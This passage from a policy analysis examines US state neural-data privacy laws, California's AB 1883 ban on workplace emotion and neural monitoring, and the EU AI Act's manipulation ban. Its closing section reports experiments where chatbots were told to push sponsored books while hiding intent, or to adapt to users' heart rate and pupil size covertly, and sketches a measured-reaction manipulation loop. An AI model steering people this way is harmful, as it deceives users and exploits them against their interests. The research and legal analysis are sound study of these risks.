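Act 101 does not define neural data or neurotechnology, gives companies no duties and sets no penalties. The original bill, H.814, would have barred electronic devices from bypassing a person's conscious decision-making without consent, according to BillTrack50's *VT H0814* (2026). That ban might have applied to implants like the one in Aflalo and colleagues' experiment, which played piano keys before its user felt any intention to play them. The bill would also have set deadlines for deleting neural data after a customer withdrew consent, and let individuals sue. Legislators removed all of these provisions and asked the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to recommend protections and definitions by 15 January 2027.

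Vermont's other law, S.71, does regulate companies. Scott signed it on 16 June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2028. Like Connecticut's law, it covers only data from the central nervous system, but it limits the purposes for which companies can use that data more strictly than most states' laws do. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explained that a company needs the customer's consent and must also show that its processing is "reasonably necessary" for the purposes for which it collected the data. Consent to a meditation app would not by itself permit the company to use the recordings for advertising or license them to drug researchers.

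Cooley noted that under this rule, a company might list advertising and AI training among its purposes from the start, then argue that both are necessary for its disclosed purposes. S.71 does not clearly rule this out, and Aadhaar had the same difficulty. S.71 also excludes transfers in a merger from its definition of a sale, so a buyer could acquire a headset company's recordings without the separate consent that a sale requires. The buyer would still need fresh consent to use the recordings for a materially new purpose incompatible with those the company disclosed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026).

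### Delaware: a rule for inferences

Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, signed HB 380 on 2 September 2026 (Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, companies in Delaware will need opt-in consent to process neural data and will have to limit processing to what is necessary and proportionate to the purposes they have disclosed.

HB 380's provision on inferences may matter more. It treats a conclusion drawn from ordinary data as sensitive when a company uses it "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). A company that inferred depression from someone's cheek movements would probably need consent whether or not the movements count as neural data, because health conditions are already a sensitive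 category. It is less clear whether inferring a passing mood would require consent, because emotions are not themselves listed as a sensitive category.

The new law also restricts sales more tightly than Vermont's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026) explained that a company may sell sensitive data only if the disclosure is strictly necessary for something the customer asked for. The company must also get the customer's consent.

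### Three products under five definitions

A company might be able to infer something about a wearer's mood from an EEG headband, an EMG silent speech device or an optical sensor like Q.ai's, but state laws treat the three devices very differently.

| Law | EEG headband | EMG silent speech device | Optical skin sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058 | Neural data, but perhaps protected only if the company uses them to identify people | Arguably neural data, with the same doubt | Probably not neural data, but "biological data" if the company uses them to identify people |
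| California SB 1223 | Yes, with extra protection when the company draws inferences | Arguable | Probably not |
| Montana SB 163 | Yes, but the maker may not be an "entity" | Probably not, because motor activity is a downstream effect | No, for the same reason |
| Connecticut SB 1295 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Vermont S.71 | Yes, from 2028 | Probably not | No |

Vermont's Act 101 would give no result for any of them, because it contains no definition to apply.

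The EMG device is the hardest to classify. Its maker could argue that it never measures nervous system activity, because muscles are not part of the nervous system. A regulator could reply that muscle voltages result directly from motor nerve signals, and that the device is valuable because it picks up those signals. Mathews advised companies to include EMG when they list data that these laws might cover. The maker has a much better argument under Montana's law, which expressly excludes motor activity.

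In Colorado, if the company used skin movements detected by the optical sensor to check that the same person was still wearing the earphone, the data would be biological data and the company would need consent. If it used the same movements to estimate whether the wearer was angry, this part of the law would probably not apply, although most people would find that use more intrusive.

A device outside these definitions may still fall under other rules. Measurements that identify someone can count as biometric data. Vermont's S.71 also protects data that a company uses to identify a physical or mental health condition, regardless of which sensor collected it. Protection is weakest for data about emotions, attention and intentions that do not amount to a health condition.

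### Who can enforce the laws, and against whom

No state gives customers a general right to sue over misuse of their neural data. California comes closest, but its private right of action covers only data breaches.

| Law | Enforcer | Penalty | Cure period | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Attorney general and district attorneys | Up to $20,000 per violation | Expired in January 2025 | Opt-in |
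| California | Attorney general and the state privacy agency | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional | No guaranteed period | Customer may limit use |
| Montana | Attorney general | $2,500 per violation, plus customers' actual losses and legal costs | None | Separate consent for different uses |
| Connecticut | Attorney general | Up to $5,000 per wilful violation | At the attorney general's discretion | Opt-in |
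| Delaware, from 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation | At the attorney general's discretion | Opt-in, and processing must be necessary |
| Vermont S.71, from 2028 | Attorney general | Up to $10,000 per violation | 60 days, until 30 June 2029, if a cure is possible | Opt-in, and processing must be necessary |
| Vermont Act 101 | None | None | None | None |

The Montana figures come from Montana Code Annotated's *30-23-106. Enforcement* (2023), which SB 163 did not change. If a court counted a separate violation for each of 10,000 customers, Montana's penalty would reach $25 million.

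Officials have had limited time to use these laws on neural data. Colorado's has been in force for just over two years, but Connecticut's has applied for only five months, and the Delaware and Vermont laws have not taken effect. Attorneys general also have to learn about a violation before they can act on it, and customers will rarely know that a company has run new software on an old recording.

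The assessments that several states require could help here. In Vermont, for instance, a company must write down the benefits and risks of processing neural data before it starts, and the attorney general can demand the document during an investigation. But someone still has to open the investigation, which Vermont's legislators recognised when they declared they would consider letting individuals sue if the attorney general did not get enough money to enforce S.71.

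The laws also leave out many organisations and people:

- *Small companies.* Colorado's law applies to organisations that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if they also profit from selling data. Mathews wrote that neural data have no threshold there, but the 2024 bill changed only definitions, and both Hunton and Spivack and Victory said the usual thresholds apply. California generally covers businesses with revenue above about $25 million, large data traders and companies that earn at least half their revenue from selling personal data. Vermont's threshold is only 3,000 people for sensitive data, and Connecticut has none.
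- *Patients.* Most of the laws exempt health information that the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, already covers. Montana exempts it only if the provider gets separate consent and follows other conditions.
- *Workers.* Colorado, Connecticut and Vermont protect people as consumers, not as employees. An employer could therefore require drivers to wear drowsiness headbands without triggering these laws. California's privacy law does cover employees, and its legislators have also considered a separate bill on workplace monitoring, AB 1883.
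- *Researchers.* Montana exempts certain scientific and clinical research if participants have given express consent.

### The gap for government use

These statutes mostly regulate companies that sell things to consumers. California's covers for-profit businesses, and Vermont's S.71 exempts certain government bodies carrying out their ordinary work. If police in Colorado put an EEG cap on a suspect, the suspect would have to rely on constitutional rights, such as the right against self-incrimination, rather than HB 24-1058. India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi* on whether such rights protect Indian suspects, an issue that consumer privacy laws don't address.

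Police could also get brain recordings from a company. S.71 lets companies comply with subpoenas and cooperate with law enforcement. Its consent rule for sales might stop a company from selling the recordings to an agency, but the agency could still demand them with a lawful order. A customer's data could therefore move from a wellness app to a criminal file without anyone breaking the consumer law. DHS's reuse of border photographs shows how quickly an agency can find a new purpose for existing records.

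Montana is the main exception. SB 163 exempts government agencies from its commercial duties but allows them to collect, store or use neurotechnology data only in line with a specific state law, or with a warrant or investigative subpoena. This restriction would apply to a police brain test as well as to a company's records. The statute also bars government bodies from getting search results from a consumer neurotechnology database unless a court has found probable cause or the customer has waived their privacy right.

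Legislators adapted the Montana rule from one on DNA databases, which police search for matches or relatives, but they never defined a neurotechnology database. It is unclear what an equivalent search of brain recordings would be. Montana's definition of a government agency includes federal bodies, but states generally cannot control how federal agencies do their work, so the rule might not bind DHS. Montana could more easily require companies to refuse requests that lack proper legal process. SB 163 does this too, but only for an "entity", which may cover only companies that deal with genetic data.

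Legislators elsewhere have started to notice the gap. Cooley counted nine neural data bills in the first six weeks of 2026, one of which applied only to government entities.

### Is neural data the right thing to protect?

The privacy law scholar Daniel Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that protecting neural data is necessary for the privacy of the mind but far from sufficient. He criticises laws that cover only the central nervous system, but his main objection is that companies can learn a great deal about mental activity from other data, which would remain true even if every state also covered the peripheral nervous system. Because the mind and body are closely connected, measurements of the body support inferences about the mind. Solove concludes that legislators need to rethink how they regulate personal data in general.

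Victory gave the example in 2025 of a company that infers someone's emotions from heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech patterns. The result may be at least as revealing as an inference from the brain, yet California and Montana exclude the kinds of data the company uses. Browsing history can also reveal what a person is thinking about, without any sensor. Preventing a headband company from inferring a customer's illness does little to keep it private if a search engine can still infer it.

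The evidence on consumer devices strengthens Solove's argument. EEG headsets are still poor at revealing specific thoughts, while a record of someone's searches may contain those thoughts in their own words. Inferences from faces and heart rates are often unreliable too, as the dispute over emotion recognition showed. That unreliability is a reason to regulate them, because a wrong conclusion about someone's state of mind can also harm that person.

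Colorado's legislators justified their neural data law with the finding that people cannot choose which neural information they disclose and are unlikely to understand what a company could later decode from it. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* defends "neuro-exceptionalism", the view that brain data need their own rules, just as genetic data do. *Mental privacy*, by Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, lists inner language, emotion and sexual orientation among the things consumer devices can infer from signals at the scalp.

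Some of these replies are weaker than they look. People can't fully control their heart rate or facial movements either, and old voice recordings may also reveal more as software improves. The claim about inner language goes well beyond what researchers have done with EEG. Yuste also said that companies already harvest neural data and sell them to third parties, according to The Record's *Neural data privacy an emerging issue as California signs protections into law*. That may be true, but a review of 30 companies that he co-wrote found only two whose policies implied that they sell data.

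The better case for starting with neural data is practical. Colorado's bill passed with only one vote against it across both chambers, but Vermont's governor vetoed a much broader privacy bill in 2024 that would have banned the sale of sensitive data and given individuals a limited right to sue. Passing a narrow law protects people sooner than waiting for a broad one to succeed, and it can set rules before companies have built large collections of brain recordings and come to depend on selling them.

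Political support has limits, though, and Vermont's H.814 lost almost every enforceable part. A narrow law could also make broader reform harder if legislators decide they have dealt with mental privacy. Mathews expected future laws to regulate troubling uses of data about thoughts and emotions, whatever sensor the data come from. Delaware's rule on inferences partly does this, and a legislature could extend it by adding emotional states and intentions to the list of sensitive categories.

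### Federal powers and the risk to state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Antonopoulos wrote in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (November 2026) that this power can cover the collection, use and sharing of neural data. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain companies not covered by HIPAA to report breaches of health records, is also likely to apply to some neurotechnology.

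A company that promises to keep brain recordings private and then sells them is deceiving its customers. But the FTC cannot enforce a promise that a company never made, and most of the companies in Genser and colleagues' review did not mention neural data explicitly. In such cases the FTC might have to argue that a practice was unfair, which requires it to show substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The harm is hard to value when a company secretly estimates someone's mood. Antonopoulos also noted that the FTC has to apply these tests case by case, and that the Food and Drug Administration, not the FTC, regulates medical devices.

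In September 2025 Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act. As introduced, the bill would instruct the FTC to study neural data and report on gaps in the law, but it would not impose new duties on companies. The study would also include related signals, such as eye movements, heart rate and facial expressions, when they can reveal a person's mental state, which would address part of Solove's objection. The bill also calls for guidance on how federal agencies buy and use neurotechnology, a subject the state consumer laws barely cover.

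Federal law could also weaken state protections, because Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, as JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States* (2025) reported. In March 2026 the White House called for federal preemption of these laws in a policy framework, according to PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI-only therapy and tightens data broker rules* (2026). Neither step overrides a state statute by itself, since that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

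The danger to neural data laws depends on how broadly Congress defines an AI law. A requirement to get consent before recording someone's brain activity applies whether or not the company uses AI, so it would probably survive a narrow definition. Connecticut's requirement that companies disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models looks more vulnerable. A federal privacy statute that replaced state privacy laws would be a greater threat, unless it protected neural data at least as well as they do.

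Companies that operate nationally have a fair complaint, because a silent speech device may need opt-in consent in one state but not in the next. States could reduce that problem without Congress by adopting the same text. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for states, has set up a committee to study mental privacy. Its chair, Nita Farahany, is working on a proposal for how states should regulate the field, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*.

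## California's ban on emotion and neural monitoring at work

Some employers already use the kinds of sensors that most state neural data laws regulate only as consumer products. One is SmartCap, an EEG headband that estimates how alert its wearer is, which the mine equipment company Wenco sells as a safety device. In China, an electric power company reportedly sends workers home or takes them off critical posts when sensors in their hats detect a problem, according to LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*

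Other uses have less to do with safety. Emotiv, the company Girardi sued in Chile, says that three companies have experimented with its technology. The software firm SAP used it to personalise training, Dell to plan employees' breaks, and the property company JLL to study whether office layouts affect performance. Call centres have gone further with emotion recognition. Software from Verint monitored whether workers at two insurers, MetLife and Humana, sounded happy and receptive, and showed supervisors which workers had needed the most prompting. A union described this system in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis prepared for California legislators.

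### Does fatigue monitoring make work safer?

The case for monitoring is strongest when a tired worker, such as a mining truck driver, could kill someone. EEG headsets are also better suited to detecting fatigue than to most other tasks. Wenco calls SmartCap's measurements "highly accurate". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited no independent test of that claim and wrote that whether such tools work as advertised "remains an open question".

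Even if the headbands' measurements are accurate, researchers would have to compare accident rates at similar sites with and without headbands to show that they prevent accidents. Headbands could also raise many false alarms. Suppose a driver is dangerously drowsy for 10 minutes in every 1,000, and a headband judges each minute correctly 90% of the time. It would catch nine of the drowsy minutes, but it would also raise an alarm in 99 of the alert ones. This may be acceptable if an alarm only tells the driver to take a break, although drivers who get 11 false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them. A manager who counts alarms to compare drivers would mostly be counting false ones.

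### What AB 1883 bans

Isaac Bryan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, introduced AB 1883 in February 2026 with the backing of the California Federation of Labor Unions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September with three other laws on AI at work, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported. AB 1883 takes effect on 1 January 2027.

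The final text of AB 1883 forbids employers to use a workplace surveillance tool that uses AI on employees to recognise, infer or predict someone's emotional state, or to collect neural data (CalMatters bill tracker, *AB 1883*, 2026). Neural data has the same meaning as in SB 1223, California's consumer law, so it includes measurements of the peripheral nervous system.

The law has no exception for consent, so an employer cannot make a banned headband lawful by having workers sign a form. Consumer laws rely heavily on consent, which makes some sense when a customer can decline to buy the product, but an employee who refuses a headband may lose their job. Emotiv told CalMatters that it opposes "covert or coercive" surveillance at work and that companies should collect brain data with consent, but consent is not enough under AB 1883.

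California's general privacy law protects employees, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California governor signs CCPA amendments* (2024) pointed out, but AB 1883 covers more employers. It applies to employers of any size and to state and local government, so it protects a police officer from being monitored through a city-issued headband, but not a suspect the officer questions.

Employees of larger companies could already ask to see, correct or delete their data, so Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center was exaggerating when she said there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). But each worker has to exercise those rights individually, whereas a ban applies even if nobody complains.

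The law probably does not cover job applicants, because it protects only current employees. The company HireVue has scored applicants on their tone of voice and choice of words in video interviews, according to a 2021 Berkeley study that state senators' staff cited.

A separate exemption covers the development of aircraft and of products or services for military, space, defence or national security purposes. It applies only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract.

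### How the bill shrank

Bryan's first version banned much more, and legislators narrowed it repeatedly between April and August 2026.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Banned emotion and gait recognition, neural data collection and most face recognition. Also banned inferring protected traits, such as religion, or protected activity, such as union organising. Workers could sue. |
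| 13 April | Added a safety clause and cut "per employee" from the penalty. |
| 18 May | Limited the face recognition ban to inferences used to fire, discipline or deactivate workers. Added the aviation and defence exemption. |
| 2 July | Dropped the limits on face and gait recognition and the bans on inferring protected traits or activity. Limited the bill to tools that use AI and reworded the safety clause. |
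| 13 August | Removed independent contractors and the right to sue. |
| 21 August | Banned using a tool "for" the two purposes, instead of any tool "capable of" them. Allowed the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law instead of requiring it. |

Business groups reasonably objected that some of the early wording, which banned tools that identify people engaged in protected activity, might have covered ordinary security cameras, because a camera "cannot turn itself off during a strike". They also argued that contractors should be excluded because a contract already sets the terms of the job. But a contract does little to protect a self-employed lorry driver who must accept monitoring to get work, and drivers are among the main users of fatigue sensors. The final law does cover temporary staff, because it treats a company that hires labour through a contractor as an employer.

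The change from "capable of" to "for" matters most for function creep. Many general-purpose AI systems can guess a speaker's mood, so the old wording might have banned software that employers use for unrelated tasks. Under the new wording, an employer may install a camera system with an emotion recognition feature as long as it doesn't use the feature. An inspector can learn a system's capabilities from its manual, but needs access to the system's records to prove that a manager temporarily switched on a feature.

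Another law signed the same day restores some of what legislators removed. SB 947 bans automated decision systems that predict a worker's behaviour, beliefs, personality or emotional state, infer protected characteristics, or identify workers who exercise their legal rights. It applies from July 2027 and lets workers sue, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's potential new employment laws are sitting on Governor Newsom's desk* (2026). A call-centre worker may therefore be able to sue over emotion scores under SB 947, though not under the law written specifically to ban them.

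### Who can enforce it, and what a violation costs

The Labor Commissioner, who mainly enforces wage and retaliation laws, can investigate employers, issue citations and go to court. Legislative staff estimated that this enforcement would cost about $2.5 million a year. Public prosecutors can also enforce the law, but their general power to enforce labour law expires on 1 January 2029, so legislators may have to extend it for prosecutors to continue.

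The California Hospital Association's *AB 1883*, an opponent's summary of the bill, reports that the bill's author agreed to remove the private right of action. But the final text says that "an employee" may recover the penalty. California's Private Attorneys General Act also lets employees sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf when an employer breaks the Labor Code, which includes AB 1883. Employees might use either provision to argue that they can still go to court, and employers would reply that legislators deliberately removed that right.

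The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law does not define a single violation. Barnes & Thornburg (2026), a law firm, warned that officials might count violations per employee, per use or per incident. Suppose a call centre uses emotion recognition on 1,000 employees for a month, with 20 shifts each and 30 scored calls a shift:

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
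|---|---|---|
| Using the tool at all | 1 | $500 |
| Each employee monitored | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| Each employee's shift | 20,000 | $10 million |
| Each scored call | 600,000 | $300 million |

The first method would cost the company 50 cents per employee, which would deter almost no one, and a court would be unlikely to adopt the last. Counting by employee seems the most natural reading, because the law allows the penalty to go "to the employee", which suggests that each violation concerns a particular person. Legislators deleted the words "per employee" in April, and an employer could cite that against this reading. But the original phrase was "per employee for each violation", so the deletion may only have stopped penalties from being multiplied by both the number of employees and the number of violations.

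In addition to the penalty, the Commissioner or a prosecutor can use a civil action to seek punitive damages, legal costs and an order to stop the monitoring.

### The safety clause, and how fatigue data could become a performance score

The ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the two banned uses. Whether a California mine can keep using SmartCap after 1 January depends on what this awkward wording means.

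Barnes & Thornburg read this as allowing safety tools only if they fall outside the ban. Under that reading, employers could not use an EEG headband. But LAist reported that employers could collect brain data for safety, and HR Dive, a trade publication, also wrote that the law would permit surveillance tools that ensure safety.

The grammar favours the wider exemption, since the condition seems to apply only to "otherwise". The narrow reading also makes the words "to ensure safety" redundant, because a tool outside the ban is lawful whatever its purpose. The bill's history gives the wider reading some support. The April version allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to draw inferences from emotional or neural data, and legislators removed that explicit condition in July. But they rewrote the whole list of banned uses at the same time, and may have just wanted a shorter way to refer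 to it. A wide exemption would also let employers avoid much of the neural data ban by describing their headbands as safety equipment.

If the wide reading prevails, fatigue data could turn into performance scores in a few small steps:

1. A trucking company issues headbands that warn drivers when they are getting drowsy.
2. The system stores the readings. Wenco says that the customer, which here means the employer, owns SmartCap's data, and it supplies software for reports and monitoring.
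3. A manager compares drivers' alarms over several months and moves the sleepiest off night shifts.
4. The company adds the same figures to annual reviews and uses them to set bonuses.

The third step still has a plausible safety purpose, but the fourth does not. The Commissioner could argue that at the fourth step the company is no longer using the headbands "to ensure safety". The company could reply that it collected the readings for safety, that fatigue is not an emotion, and that AB 1883 has no rule against reusing data. AB 1883 also doesn't require employers to delete readings or limit who sees them. SB 947 would help if the company disciplined or dismissed a driver based solely on an automated score, but its rules on such decisions may not cover bonuses.

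Alexander Kies, a researcher at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, expects employers to start by monitoring fatigue and then use brain data for management decisions. "These management tasks would creep in," he told CalMatters. The union letter likewise described call-centre software that coached workers and also produced reports on them for supervisors.

A purpose limitation rule would address this more directly. State Senator Tom Umberg proposed one in a separate bill on brain-computer interfaces, which would let companies use the data only for the purpose they collected it for and require them to delete it afterward, according to Government Technology's *Calif. Bill Would Regulate Brain-Computer Interface Data*.

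### Should the law regulate uses or sensors?

If the narrow reading prevails, the trucking company could replace its headbands with cameras that track drivers' eyelids. The cameras would not collect neural data, and drowsiness is arguably not an emotional state, so the company could probably produce the same fatigue scores and use them in the same reviews.

José M. Muñoz's proposal to govern neurodata by how they are used, not where they come from, could solve this kind of problem. A driver who loses a bonus because of a drowsiness score is no better off if the score came from a camera instead of a brain sensor. Nita Farahany has said that brain data currently reveal less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate do. Earlier neural data laws mostly regulated data by their source. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation told KFF Health News that the laws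 in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect the data themselves, not to regulate the algorithms that use them.

AB 1883 combines the two. Its emotion ban regulates a use, so it covers an employer who infers anger from a worker's voice, face, typing or cheek muscles. This avoids much of Solove's objection to laws that protect only neural data. But a rule about uses has to define them precisely, and AB 1883 doesn't define "emotional state". Stress probably counts, but it is doubtful whether attention and fatigue do. Burger King's AI assistant, which detects whether employees use phrases associated with friendliness, may be lawful because it recognises words and is not presented as inferring the speaker's feelings.

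The neural data ban regulates a source of data, which can make it too broad. The California company Cognixion makes a headset that lets people with ALS use their eyes, head movements and brain signals to send emails and messages to colleagues. An employer who provided one to a disabled employee would be supplying an AI device that collects neural data. The employer could argue that it isn't using a surveillance tool "on" the employee, who controls the device, but the law defines such tools broadly enough to leave doubt. The same doubt applies to EMG wristbands and silent speech headphones issued for hands-free work, if a court treats muscle signals as measurements of the peripheral nervous system.

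Even so, a ban on collection is easier to enforce than a rule about uses, because an inspector can see whether workers are wearing headbands. It also leaves the company no old recordings to analyse when the software improves. Enforcing a rule about uses depends on finding out what a manager later did with the recordings. Muñoz's approach therefore suits fatigue monitoring best if the law also limits what employers can keep, for example by requiring devices to alert only the driver and delete the readings at the end of the shift.

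## AI manipulation and the European Union's prohibitions

AB 1883 stops employers from monitoring workers' emotions, but it doesn't stop companies from using similar signals to sell to customers. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act covers parts of both problems. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned certain kinds of harmful manipulation by AI and the use of AI to infer emotions at work and in education. The manipulation ban partly addresses the fear that AI could learn how to influence people by monitoring their bodily reactions.

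### How a measured-reaction loop would work

Suppose a chatbot is talking to someone who is wearing a headset. The feared process has four steps, which then repeat:

1. The chatbot makes an argument or an offer.
2. The headset measures a reaction, such as a change in heart rate, pupil size or brain activity.
3. Software turns the measurement into an estimate, for example that the person is interested or annoyed.
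4. The chatbot adjusts its next message, and the next reaction shows whether the change worked.

Companies already use a slower method when they test which advertisements lead to purchases. Purchases are too rare to reveal much about any one customer. Suppose 4% of people accept an offer made at a random moment and 6% accept it when they are tired. A company would need to make roughly 1,900 offers of each kind to detect that difference reliably. With a million customers, it could collect the data in a morning, but collecting that much from one customer would take about two years at five offers a day. A sensor might let the company learn about an individual much faster, because it can record a reaction to every sentence.

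The third step is the weakest because a faster pulse, like the signs of stress that airport officers looked for, does not show its cause. A chatbot that learned to raise people's pulses would therefore not necessarily sell them more.

### How persuasive AI is, and how much personal data helps

AI can persuade people without any sensors. In the study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.76 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, more than a third of the effect remained.

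Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried telling the models what participants thought and why, training models on personal details, and using those details to choose between possible replies. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

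One of the techniques resembles the feared loop. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 points for openly available models, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. The system had learned from the measured reactions of earlier participants, so it didn't need a sensor on the current participant.

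*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. It also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly, which doesn't require knowing anything about the listener.

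A smaller experiment is often cited as evidence that personal data matter more. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, gender and political affiliation. The odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human without them.

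Isolating the effect of the personal data, though, requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article reported a statistically significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fixed the calculation error that had produced it in *Author Correction* (September 2026). The estimated gain from personal data is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

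Other results are also mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A chatbot that misread someone's mood might likewise become less persuasive.

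These results don't rule out a larger effect from sensor data. Most of this research used fixed facts about people, such as their age or politics, whereas a sensor measures how someone is reacting now. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also cites the view that personalisation works only with richer psychological information, such as personality traits.

Chatbots can be effective at selling as well as arguing. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to receive, from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored:

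| How people chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% |

The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference. Participants were not spending their own money, so the chatbot might have less influence over an expensive purchase. Even so, the experiment shows that disclosure alone may not protect customers, and that a company can steer them without measuring their bodies.

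### Chatbots that receive heart-rate or brain data

Only one experiment appears to have measured whether bodily signals make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual reality headsets each argue with a chatbot in four conversations. In two of these, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

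Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, the signals were associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale. Participants moved towards that position in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without.

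These differences are large, but the signals may not have caused them. The chatbot without the signals also wasn't instructed to infer the person's state and adapt to it, so the instructions alone might have made the other version more persuasive. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, which may have made it sound more confident. Giving it the same instructions with another person's heart rate would separate these explanations. In a preliminary test, judges noticed emotional adaptation far more often when the chatbot had both the data and the instructions than when it had only the instructions. The data therefore influenced what the chatbot wrote, but this doesn't show that it inferred the person's state correctly.

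Halfway through each session, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could read their signals. The advantage in the ratings then shrank to 0.33 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Because participants were always told at the same point, the order of the conversations might explain the drop. One participant said of the chatbot's use of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

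No published experiment appears to have measured an increase in persuasion from using brain signals. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) used EEG signs of satisfaction to adapt a model's answers to the user's preferences. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) described a planned study in which a model would show a single bold message or pulsing icons when EEG and eye tracking detected that the user was distracted. Both techniques are meant to help the user, but advertisers could use them too.

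*Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces* (2026) proposed a good way to test whether EEG improves an adaptive system. Researchers would compare a system that adapts to users' behaviour with an identical one that also receives EEG data, and would shuffle the labels on the brain data to catch gains due to chance. The proposal concerns speech and language support, but the same design would work for persuasion.

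For now, ordinary chatbots are a better-documented risk than chatbots that read brain signals. Montana's neural data law excludes pupil dilation, one of the signals that Wei and colleagues used.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans manipulation only under certain conditions. The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, which work without the person noticing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, legislators added other manipulative and deceptive techniques and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it.

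The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out what a regulator has to show:

- A company sold, put into service or used an AI system.
- The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aimed to distort someone's behaviour materially, or had that effect. They must substantially reduce the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
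- The resulting behaviour caused significant harm to someone, or was reasonably likely to.

The regulator also needs a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

*Recital 29*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act, mentions machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality because they allow more control over what stimuli people receive. That concern covers what a device shows or does to its wearer, but the measured-reaction loop also depends on what the device reads.

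The Commission's guidelines give an example of AI reading information from the brain. A game uses a headset that detects brain activity, and its AI secretly trains the player's brain to reveal private information, such as bank details. This example is hard to fit under the ban, because the Act requires a distorted decision, and a player whose brain signals reveal a bank detail may not have made one.

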